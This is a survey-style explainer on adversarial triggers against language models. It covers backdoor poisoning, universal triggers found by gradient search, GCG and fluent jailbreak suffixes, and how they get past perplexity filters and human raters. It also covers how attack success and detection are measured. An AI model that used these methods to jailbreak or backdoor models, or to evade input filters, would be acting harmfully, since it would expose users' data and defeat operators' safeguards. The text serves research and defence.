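# Adversarial triggers written by language models: fluency, style, attack success and detection

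## Adversarial triggers and how they are measured

An adversarial trigger is a piece of text, or a style of writing, that makes a language model misbehave. The result can be as minor as a misclassified film review or as serious as a chatbot complying with a request it should refuse. The term covers attacks on small classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and on the large generative models behind today's assistants. Early triggers were mostly stray words, fixed sentences and strings of gibberish. Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models write triggers instead, expecting fluent text to be harder to notice. Whether it is harder to notice, and how useful the attacks are, depends a good deal on the definitions of detection and success, which differ between published studies.

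### Triggers with and without tampering

An *inference-time trigger* works on a model nobody has tampered with. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that one common word can be enough. Their models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. With the word "nobody" at the front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Another model's accuracy on those pairs fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. An attacker needs to control only the input text to use such a trigger. To choose the word, however, the researchers used the internals of two models. The same word then did nearly as much damage to a third model that they had not used in the search.

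A *backdoor trigger* works because someone has prepared the model to respond to it. Dai, Chen and Li (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted a trigger sentence into between 50 and 500 negative reviews, labelled those reviews positive and added them to a classifier's training data. Later work usually gives "I watched this 3D movie" as the example of such a sentence. There is no particular reason for a classifier trained on clean data to react to the trigger, but the poisoned one associates it with positive reviews. The attacker can then add it to any negative review to have that review classified as positive.

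The attacker therefore has to reach the model twice, once before or during training and once in use. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, since a backdoor that activated at random would soon be noticed. With generative models, an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training data. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors either by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or by adding hidden instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's input. They assume an attacker who supplies the model to a company and later sends the trigger in an ordinary email or support ticket.

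This difference in access affects how every number that follows should be read. A backdoor trigger that works 95% of the time can't be compared directly with an inference-time trigger that works 30% of the time, because the backdoor attacker could also change the model to respond to the trigger.

### Where triggers come from

*Hand-written triggers*, which a person makes up, include the 3D-movie sentence and rare strings such as "cf". Attackers like the rare strings because ordinary writers never use them. Anyone who reads the poisoned text will probably notice either kind.

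A program finds a *search-based trigger* by trying many token changes and keeping those that best serve the attack. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) "Nobody" is an unusually readable search-based trigger, because a plain search does not favour real phrases over nonsense. It is also a *universal trigger*, meaning that the same word works when added to many different inputs, so whoever finds it can pass it on to people who have no access to the model.

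A *generated trigger* is one that a language model was prompted or trained to write. In the simplest case, the attacker asks a commercial model to rewrite ordinary sentences in a chosen manner. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) did this without training a model, whereas an earlier style attack required a collection of texts in the desired style and a purpose-built rewriting model. Triggers made this way may contain no recurring string to look for. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors, separates explicit triggers, such as characters and sentences, from implicit ones, such as style and syntax.

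### Two meanings of stylistic matching

Talk of triggers that "match a style" runs together two aims that are close to being opposites.

A *style trigger* sets off the backdoor through the style of a text, so no particular word has to recur. The attacker rewrites the planted training examples in a style such as biblical English, and later uses the same style to rewrite any text they want the model to misclassify. The style must differ enough from the rest of the training data for the model to learn to predict the attacker's label from it.

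*Context matching* means writing the trigger to resemble the ordinary text around it. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) describes a system that generates a new trigger for each input. The triggers scored as less natural on their own than the full texts containing them, and the paper infers from this that they are closely tied to their surroundings. Since the wording changes every time, the poisoned model must be responding to something the triggers share other than a fixed phrase.

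An attacker wants a style distinct enough for the model to learn but ordinary enough for a reader to overlook. You et al. concede that more distinct styles may work better but also be easier to spot as outliers, and they suppose that a "sweet spot" exists in between. Testing this empirical claim requires measuring both attack success and visibility.

### Attack success rate

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack achieves its goal:

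ASR = (triggered inputs that produce the attacker's outcome) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on which inputs are included in the denominator. *BITE* (2022), a paper on a word-based backdoor, counts only test items whose true label differs from the one the attacker wants. Without that restriction, the ASR overstates the attack's success. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the attacker wants "positive". An accurate classifier that ignores the trigger will still label about half the set positive, so an attack with no effect has an ASR of about 50%. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate name, label flip rate, for the restricted measure.

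When a model generates its answers, researchers also need a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. Wallace and colleagues, attacking systems that answer questions from a passage, required the answer to match their chosen phrase exactly. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, have no such phrase, so a judge has to rule on each response. The judge may be a person, a check for set phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge's ruling is only a proxy for the criterion of interest. If an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts, and the judge recognises every success but also counts 10% of the failures as successes, the reported rate is 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%.

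Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that studies aggregate attempts differently. Some score one response per prompt, while others sample many and keep the best. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of fifty will succeed about 92% of the time. The same attack on the same model could therefore appear in one table at 5% and in another at 92%, with no mistake in either. They conclude that two rates can support a comparison if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

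### Why the rate needs a baseline

A model that gave the attacker's answer to every input would have an ASR of 100%, even though the trigger had no effect. Ruling this out requires the *false positive rate* (FPR), which in backdoor studies is the share of ordinary inputs that also produce the attacker's behaviour.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures both attack success and accidental activation. It studies models that can use software tools and have a backdoor that leaks the user's data when a query contains certain words. The researchers ran 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones for each configuration, and the attack success rate was above 94% in all of them. One-word triggers also activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, depending on the model, while five-word combinations did so on 0.1%. For a service with 100,000 ordinary queries a day, that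 would mean roughly 1,000 accidental leaks with a one-word trigger and 100 with a five-word combination, and each leak could lead someone to discover the backdoor.

For classifiers, the usual check is *clean accuracy*, the attacked model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reports that a film-review classifier had an accuracy of 93.0% before poisoning and between 94.2% and 94.6% after five different poisoning attacks, so an owner who ran the normal tests would see nothing wrong. However, clean accuracy is less sensitive than the FPR. A backdoor that fires by accident on one input in a hundred can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide.

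Inference-time triggers also need a baseline, which is the model's error rate on the same inputs without the trigger. If a model gets 10% of questions wrong by itself and 12% wrong with an added sentence, a reported success rate of 12% overstates the sentence's effect, because most of those errors were there without it.

Style triggers call for one more control, and it has produced an awkward result. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave style-rewritten test texts to models that had never seen poisoned data. On a hate-speech dataset rewritten in biblical style, the clean model gave the attacker's label to 89.55% of the texts; the poisoned model gave it to 90.67%. Nearly all of the apparent success had nothing to do with the backdoor. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference, which they call ASRD:

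ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model |, on the same triggered texts

The poisoned model's error rate was 1.1 points higher than the clean model's in the biblical case, but about 91 points higher for an inserted trigger word on film reviews (100% against 8.92%). The researchers give two reasons why the difference was so small for rewritten text. Some rewrites were so unlike the training data that any model might misread them, and others had changed the meaning of the text, so the attacker's label was now correct. The rewrites came from an older style-transfer system, so the percentages may not hold for modern language models, but a study of style triggers without a clean-model control is still hard to interpret.

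### How much poison, and with which labels

The *poisoning rate* measures how much of the training data is poisoned, but papers define it differently. You and colleagues use the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, while *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the proportion of poisoned examples in the whole training set. Adding 346 poisoned reviews to the 6,920 film reviews that You and colleagues used gives a rate of 5.0% by their definition and 4.8% by the survey's. This difference hardly matters at low rates. The size of the dataset matters more, since a rate of 1% means 69 poisoned texts in the film reviews but 1,080 in the collection of 108,000 news articles from the same experiments.

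In *clean-label poisoning*, every planted example has a correct label. An attacker who wants a classifier to treat biblical English as a sign of positive sentiment plants only reviews in biblical English that really are positive. This suits an attacker who can contribute texts but cannot control how others label them, and it evades defences that look for mislabelled texts. NIST considers this the more realistic setting, but says it typically requires more poisoned samples.

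Claims that an attack is clean-label need to be checked. In a study by You and Lowd, seven students judged the sentiment of planted reviews. The majority agreed with the label for only 17.7% of reviews from an attack that forces text into a fixed sentence structure, compared with 92.9% of untouched reviews. The samples were small, about twenty texts per attack, but the large gap suggests that mislabelled examples contributed to some of the attack's success.

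### Perplexity

The most common automatic measure of whether a trigger looks odd is *perplexity*. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities.

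If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, and the sum is −4.159. The average negative log-probability is 1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.8. One can read this as the model being, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 0.0001, as it might be in a meaningless string, the sum would be −11.983, the average 2.996 and the perplexity 20.

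One unlikely token therefore multiplies the perplexity of a four-token text by seven. In a forty-token text with the same alternating probabilities, the same substitution raises perplexity only from 2.8 to 3.4, so a short trigger in a long document can have little effect on the average.

There is also no natural perplexity threshold for filtering out poisoned texts. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports average perplexities for unmodified texts of about 52 for news articles, 296 for film reviews and 660 for a collection of abusive and harmless messages. A cut-off that suits the news articles would reject most ordinary messages. The film reviews score high partly because the dataset stores them as lower-case fragments with stray spaces around the punctuation. A language model that rewrites such a fragment tends to tidy it up, which gives the poisoned version a lower perplexity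 than the original. A filter that rejects only high scores will let it through.

### Grammar, similarity, raters and judges

Grammar checkers can detect errors that an attack introduces. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran an open-source checker on texts from two attacks that swap words for synonyms. For one attack, half of the altered texts contained more errors than their originals, including errors that people rarely make. Error counts are weak evidence in informal settings, however, because people's own writing also contains mistakes (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023). Generated triggers mostly pass a grammar check, and in some settings a text with no mistakes may be unusual.

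Similarity scores compare the altered text with the original, usually by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the two. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) uses such a score, along with perplexity and grammar errors, as its quantitative evidence of stealth. Similarity is useful for checking that an attack has kept the meaning, but it is a flawed measure of detectability because a defender usually has no original to compare with the altered text. Clumsy insertions also score high, because adding one sentence leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

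You and Lowd show how misleading this can be. They gave seven students pages that mixed ten clean reviews with ten planted ones and asked them to pick the ones that stood out. In the table, ParaScore is an automatic measure of similarity to the original, where a higher score means a closer match. The last column gives the average change in perplexity. All the attacks used a poisoning rate of 5%.

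| Alteration to the reviews | ASR | Planted reviews the raters missed | ParaScore | Perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence inserted | 95.7% | 22.1% | 0.939 | −123.2 |
| Biblical English | 99.6% | 36.4% | 0.883 | −270.7 |
| Old-fashioned diction only | 99.7% | 45.0% | 0.896 | −257.2 |
| Style of tweets | 95.9% | 54.3% | 0.884 | −244.7 |
| Conversational tone | 83.3% | 76.4% | 0.905 | −289.9 |
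| Rewriting with no style named | 10.9% | 93.6% | 0.913 | −266.9 |

The inserted sentence has the best similarity score but was the easiest to detect. It lowered the average perplexity, presumably because a plain English sentence reads more smoothly than the fragments around it. The table also suggests that the hoped-for compromise between attack success and concealment is possible, at least for film reviews. Rewriting without any style was very hard to detect but rarely succeeded, while full biblical English succeeded often but was easy to detect. The conversational tone succeeded somewhat less often than biblical English and was much harder to detect.

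Human ratings come closest to measuring what matters, but they are not fully reliable. The students in You and Lowd's study had practised on examples and saw pages on which half the reviews were planted. Someone skimming thousands of texts with only a few planted would surely miss more. Recruitment also matters. When You and colleagues tried an online crowdwork platform, the workers' sentiment labels were barely better than chance, even on unaltered reviews. The wording of the question matters too. Morris and colleagues argue that raters will call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed, and that researchers should ask directly whether the meaning is preserved.

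An attack's success rate can evidently vary widely with the standard of quality its altered text must meet. In the researchers' own results, judges could tell real film-review sentences from altered ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers tightened the attack's limits on meaning and grammar until judges managed only 58.8%, its success rate on the same dataset dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%.

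A language model can also judge whether a text looks suspicious, which is cheap and allows far larger samples. Its verdicts need to be checked against what they are meant to measure, a problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe for judges of attack success. When one language model grades another's prose, it may well rate as natural the smooth phrasing that a person familiar with the source would find strange. Unless the prompt includes samples of the surrounding material, the judge also has no basis for assessing what belongs there.

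Perplexity and grammar checks have the same limitation, because they measure only the text and not how well it fits where it appears. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing the opening of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Am I gonna". The line keeps its meaning and stays grammatical, but no one who knows the period would take it for Shakespeare's. They add that what counts as suspicious differs between a kindergartner's homework and an academic paper. A polished biblical sentence likewise stands out among hastily written film reviews, however low its perplexity.

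## Universal triggers found by gradient search, and attempts to make them readable

Most later work on universal triggers uses the search that produced "nobody" as its baseline. On other tasks it usually returned gibberish. Several groups have since tried to make it produce readable phrases, which generally made the attacks somewhat less successful. On some datasets almost any odd word works as a trigger, so it is hard to say how much the search contributes.

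### How the search picks a word

Testing every word in the vocabulary at every position of a trigger would require running the model on a whole batch of inputs for each swap. Wallace and colleagues avoid most of these runs by estimating each swap's effect. They adapted their technique from *HotFlip* (2017), an attack that fools classifiers by changing single characters.

The estimate relies on the fact that a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the label the attacker wants, so the attacker wants it low. The gradient of the loss tells how it would change if the numbers in an embedding moved slightly. For position i in the trigger, the search looks for the token whose embedding e′ gives the lowest value of

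(e′ − eᵢ)ᵀ ∇L

where eᵢ is the embedding of the current token and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that position, averaged over a batch of inputs. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, or roughly the distance moved times the slope.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current token is at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). A candidate at (0.0, 0.9) differs from the current token by (−0.2, 0.8), so the estimated change in loss is −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9. A candidate at (0.6, 0.3) differs by (0.4, 0.2), so the estimate is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The search would rank the first candidate higher.

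An attack on a film-review classifier starts with the trigger "the the the". In one iteration, the program puts these words in front of a batch of positive reviews, computes the loss for the label "negative" and works out the gradient at each of the three positions. It uses the gradient to estimate the loss for every word in the vocabulary at the first position, which takes one vector product per word, and shortlists the best 20. These estimates are linear and can be badly wrong because word embeddings lie far apart, so the program runs the classifier with each shortlisted word in place and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. It does the same for the second and third positions, then moves on to a new batch, until the trigger stops improving. Averaging over the batch makes the trigger universal, since a word that helps with only one review has little influence on the average. Later attacks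 on chat models search for suffixes in a similar way.

### Results on three tasks

For the film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express sentiment, because adding a word like "amazing" to a negative review would change what the review says. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

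On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs behind the "nobody" result, the attack's success depended on the correct label. For entailment pairs, each of the five best trigger words brought accuracy below 2% on all three models, including the one the researchers had kept out of the search. For contradiction pairs, the best words lowered accuracy much less, by an average of 8 points on one model and 19 on the held-out one. The researchers suspect that models lean towards "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap in any particular pair.

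The third task was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The researchers fixed a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it. They added the resulting trigger to the front of every paragraph and counted a success only when the model's answer exactly matched the false one. The first two columns below are for the model they used in the search, and the last three are for models they attacked with the same trigger.

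| Question | Full trigger | Planted answer alone | QANet | ELMo-based model | Character-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 28.6% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Why | 31.6% | 0.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |

The success rate is close to 50% for three of the four question types, but the planted answer alone accounts for some of that. On "when" questions, the words found by the search add about 15 points. The planted answer also contributes to the success rate when triggers are transferred to other models. On "when" questions, QANet returned the planted date 20.8% of the time with the full trigger and 19.2% with the date alone, so the search added almost nothing.

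The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. The researchers obtained it on the ELMo-based model after deleting words from the trigger one at a time and querying that model to see which deletions helped, so it does not measure transfer alone. The test included only 155 "why" questions.

In a further experiment, cutting every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", raised the triggers' success on the original model to 100% for "who", "when" and "where". This suggests that the triggers work because the model largely selected text of the right type, such as a date, in surroundings where answers tend to occur.

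### Why a single word can be enough

The SNLI result has a simpler explanation, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had found before anyone searched for triggers, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, and they took shortcuts. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs. A basic classifier that saw only the second sentence got the label right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every sentence in the data that contains "nobody is" has the label "contradiction".

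One can find such words by counting, with no access to any model. The usual score is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Pointwise mutual information is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody" has the highest score for contradiction. When Wallace and colleagues used high-scoring words as triggers instead of running the search, "tv" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45% and "no" reduced it to 2.26%. "Nobody", which the search had found, reduced it to 0.15%, only about one percentage point lower than "tv".

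Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers, because a trigger can change the meaning of the input. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) ran the same kind of search against a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the top 18 triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". Adding "none" to the front of a true claim arguably makes it false, in which case "refuted" is the correct answer. When the researchers added a second term to the search that rewarded triggers for preserving the claim's meaning, only one of the top 18 was a negation, and the attack was much weaker. The original search had reduced the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) on supported claims from 0.94 to 0.06, while the search with the added term reduced it only to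 0.70.

The same doubt applies to "nobody" on SNLI, but not to every trigger. "Championship" is not a negation, yet it reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1% on all three models.

### Searching among readable phrases

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), which uses a small text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. The search adjusts the numbers instead of choosing words directly, so most candidates at least resemble English.

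The attack begins with a random list n₀. The generator produces a phrase from it, the program puts the phrase in front of a batch of inputs, and the gradient shows how the classifier's loss would change if the numbers moved. Each step then updates the list:

nₜ₊₁ = Π [ nₜ + η ∇L ]

Here L is the loss on the correct label, and the update has a plus sign because the attacker wants to raise that loss. The step size is η, and Π moves the list back whenever it gets more than a set distance from n₀. Without that limit, the search could reach inputs unlike any the generator was trained on, and the generator would then produce nonsense. NUTS takes 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. It then adds the classifier's accuracy to 0.05 times the trigger's loss under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and chooses the trigger with the lowest total.

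The result is still a search-based trigger. An example for positive film reviews is "the accident forced the empty windows shut down".

Song and colleagues measured naturalness in three ways:

- **Word frequency.** The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur on average 14 times in the training data, against about 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. NUTS triggers came much closer to ordinary text.
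- **GPT-2 loss**, which is the logarithm of perplexity. NUTS triggers scored better than the baseline's on both tasks, and on SNLI they scored better than the genuine sentences.
- **Grammar errors**, counted by two online checkers. On film reviews, the checkers found errors in 12.5% and 21.9% of the words in NUTS triggers, against 15.6% and 28.1% for the baseline.

The grammar result for film reviews is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The triggers listed for that task contain only 32 words per method, and the percentages correspond exactly to 4 errors against 5 on one checker and 7 against 9 on the other. The gap on SNLI was wider on at least one checker (8.3% against 20.8%).

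Crowd workers gave clearer evidence that the NUTS triggers were more natural than the baseline's. Shown one trigger from each method, 78% chose the NUTS trigger as more natural and 11% chose the baseline's. But when they judged texts one at a time, they called only 44% of the NUTS texts natural, compared with 23% for the baseline and 83% for genuine text.

Song and colleagues describe their triggers as slightly less successful than the baseline. That is fair for eight-word triggers on SNLI, where both methods reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to zero, and accuracy on contradictions fell to 26.8% with NUTS and 23.0% with the baseline. The gap was larger on film reviews. Eight-word NUTS triggers reduced accuracy to 27.0% on positive reviews and 8.6% on negative ones, compared with 15.5% and 2.9% for the baseline. With three-word triggers, the difference on positive reviews was substantial,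 at 43.0% for NUTS and 18.9% for the baseline. Some of the readable SNLI triggers, such as "there is no", are plain negations, so they have the problem that Atanasova and colleagues identified.

### Adding fluency to the objective

A more direct approach keeps the token search but penalises triggers to which a language model assigns low probability. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, tried this on triggers meant to provoke toxic replies from a chatbot. The penalty reduced average perplexity from about 10 million to about 10,000, but the triggers were still obvious gibberish. They also searched for a single word and had a dialogue model write a whole remark around it that fit the conversation so far. Those remarks had a perplexity of about 160, compared with 39 for ordinary conversation. Human raters judged all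 three attacks to succeed roughly 20% of the time. The fluent remarks could still stand out, because the strongest version of the attack chose the most toxic remark available.

Atanasova and colleagues had taken a similar step in fact checking, where they trained GPT-2 to write complete claims that contained a trigger word. The claims read well, averaging 4.48 out of 5 for quality, but many did not end up with the intended label. In both studies a language model wrote the text, but a search still found the key word.

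Arockiaraj, in *Sensible Universal Adversarial Triggers*, combines a fluency penalty with a grammatical filter. The paper appeared in 2026, but it cites nothing later than 2021 and thanks a project mentor, so it probably describes an older student project. The method takes 100 candidates for each of three positions from the gradient search and keeps only sequences that fit a common pattern of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. It then looks for the sequence with the highest score:

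score = classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

The constant 5 doesn't affect the ranking, and the penalty is very light. A phrase with a perplexity of 1,200 loses only 0.05 points relative to one with a perplexity of 200, so the term can exclude the worst gibberish but barely separates awkward phrases from natural ones. Most of the readability presumably comes from the filter.

The readable trigger cut accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.04 on positive film reviews and from about 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones. The paper presents this as better than the search by Wallace and colleagues, which cut accuracy to 0.09 on both in the paper's own rerun. However, the readable trigger was stronger only on positive reviews and was slightly weaker on negative ones.

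The more serious problem is that the triggers contain sentiment words, as in "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film is at best mixed, so a classifier that calls it negative has not made much of a mistake. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words to prevent this, so the figure of 0.04 can't be compared with the 29.1% they reported.

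Arockiaraj also tested a defence, adversarial training, in which the program repeatedly generates new triggers and retrains the classifier on reviews that contain them. In the headline result, accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48. In the detailed results, which concern negative reviews, it rose from 0.03 to 0.49 after 100 rounds, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

### Random and hand-picked words

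The paper's appendix may be its most useful part. It compares four ways of choosing a single word to put before the second sentence in SNLI. The random words must be the best of many draws, since the same procedure produced "pointless sooooo lifeless" on film reviews. For the hand-picked word, the researchers thought of one or two plausible options and kept the better one. The nearest-neighbour method takes a small step along the gradient and picks the closest word. All figures are accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

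| Correct label → attacker's label | No trigger | Random | Hand-picked | Nearest neighbour | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → contradiction | 91.0% | 0.6% (sisters) | 5.1% (except) | 0.06% (nobody) | 0.12% (mars) |
| Entailment → neutral | 91.0% | 0.2% (zombie) | 19.6% (spaghetti) | 0.2% (no) | under 0.1% (joyously) |
| Neutral → contradiction | 88.1% | 3.5% (no) | 41.2% (except) | 0.5% (cat) | 2.6% (cats) |
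| Neutral → entailment | 88.1% | 10.4% (rats) | 95.7% (because) | 1.4% (mars) | 1.4% (mars) |
| Contradiction → entailment | 79.5% | 66.7% (talents) | 69.6% (because) | 66.7% (touching) | 66.1% (amusing) |
| Contradiction → neutral | 79.5% | 66.1% (festival) | 89.7% (spaghetti) | 66.0% (anxiously) | 59.5% (joyously) |

In four of the six rows, the best random word comes within one percentage point of the gradient search. The hand-picked word comes close in only two rows (entailment to contradiction and contradiction to entailment), and in two others it makes the model more accurate than it is without a trigger.

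The measured benefit of the search depends heavily on the baseline. In the third row, the search seems to be worth 85 points compared with no trigger and almost 39 compared with the hand-picked "except". Compared with the best random word, it is worth about one point, and the simpler nearest-neighbour method does better than the search. With a weak baseline, the search gets credit for damage that nearly any unusual word would have done. One or two guesses by a person are a particularly weak baseline for a program that can try thousands of words.

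Accuracy also doesn't show which wrong answer the model gave. The trigger "Mars" reduced accuracy on neutral pairs to 1.4% in an attack meant to produce "entailment", but Wallace and colleagues found that triggers rarely push a model towards that label. The model probably answered "contradiction", in which case the attack failed to produce its target label.

Song and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing their gradient search, NUTS, with the best of 256 random phrases from their generator. On entailment pairs, the random phrases did as well as NUTS, and both brought accuracy below 0.1%. The search did help on negative film reviews, where the best random eight-word phrase left accuracy at 39.7% and NUTS reduced it to 8.6%.

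Attacks that swap words for synonyms have the same problem. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found that random swaps fooled a model on 18.7% of SNLI examples, while elaborate search methods fooled it on about 18% to 21%. The similarity rules were so strict that replaceable words had fewer than three permitted replacements on average, which left the search methods almost nothing to choose from. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, note that new methods often come with new rules about which changes are allowed. Unless two methods choose from the same options, the higher success rate of one may be due to looser rules rather than better search, as happened when sentiment words came back into the film-review triggers.

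However, universal triggers do not depend on SNLI's quirks. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. They searched for one suffix per dataset, which reversed the model's decision on 43% of documents not used in the search, while an ordinary neutral note reversed none.

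## Fluent and unreadable suffixes under a perplexity filter

Readable triggers tend to succeed less often than unreadable ones, so making a trigger readable helps an attacker only if the target checks its input. The simplest automatic check is a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a set threshold. Several groups have tested such filters on jailbreaks, some with gibberish suffixes and some with fluent text. The filters stopped almost every gibberish suffix in short prompts but few of the fluent attacks, and in one setting the attackers' text had a lower perplexity than the genuine documents.

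### How GCG builds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known gibberish attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker leaves a harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, typically of 20 tokens. A chat model that has started its answer by agreeing will often carry on and comply, so the search looks for the suffix that makes an agreeing opening as probable as possible:

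L(suffix) = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

In each round, the program uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position, much as in the search that found "nobody". It then makes many copies of the suffix and, in each copy, swaps one randomly chosen token for a random one from that position's shortlist. It runs the target model on every copy and starts the next round from the one with the lowest loss. Adding up the loss over many requests gives a universal trigger.

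This loss does not reward readability, and the suffixes come out as mixtures of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed perplexity filtering as a defence, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (cited by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026, in *Breaking the Assumptions*). Ordinary messages score much lower. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) used four language models to score 5,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. Ninety percent of the messages scored below 245 on one model and below 536 on another, so a perplexity means little without the name of the model that computed it.

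### Fluent search and trained writers

COLD-Attack (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds fluency to the goals of the search. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each position of the suffix, then gradually adjusts the scores, using gradients and some random noise, to make the suffix read well and the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It turns the scores into words only at the end. AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, which is largely why its text is fluent, and makes new prompts by recombining and rewording the most successful ones.

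*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) restricts the search to tokens that the target model rates as fairly probable. It ranks these tokens by how much each one narrows the gap between the model's scores for refusing and agreeing at the first word of its reply. Most of the resulting suffixes had perplexities 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than GCG's.

Turbal and colleagues get their candidate tokens from a second language model. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. The prompt starts as 80 blanks. In each round the diffusion model proposes probable tokens for some of the positions. The program fills any remaining blanks provisionally, so that the target model has a complete text to read, and keeps the proposal with the lowest loss. GCD chooses among candidates in the same way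 as GCG, but it has no need of gradients. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = attack loss + β × perplexity

where β sets how heavily the search penalises odd text.

These methods search for their text, whereas AdvPrompter and GASP train a language model to write suffixes, so their suffixes are generated triggers. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) train AdvPrompter by alternating between two stages. In the first, a search builds suffixes token by token from AdvPrompter's own most probable continuations, keeping those that make the target more likely to comply. In the second, AdvPrompter trains on the suffixes found. After training, it can write a suffix for a new request without a new search. GASP, by Basani and Zhang (2024), needs only the target's text replies. It starts with a model trained on a collection of suffixes and explores variations with Bayesian optimisation,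 which finds good candidates in few trials. It then trains the model further to prefer the suffixes that did best.

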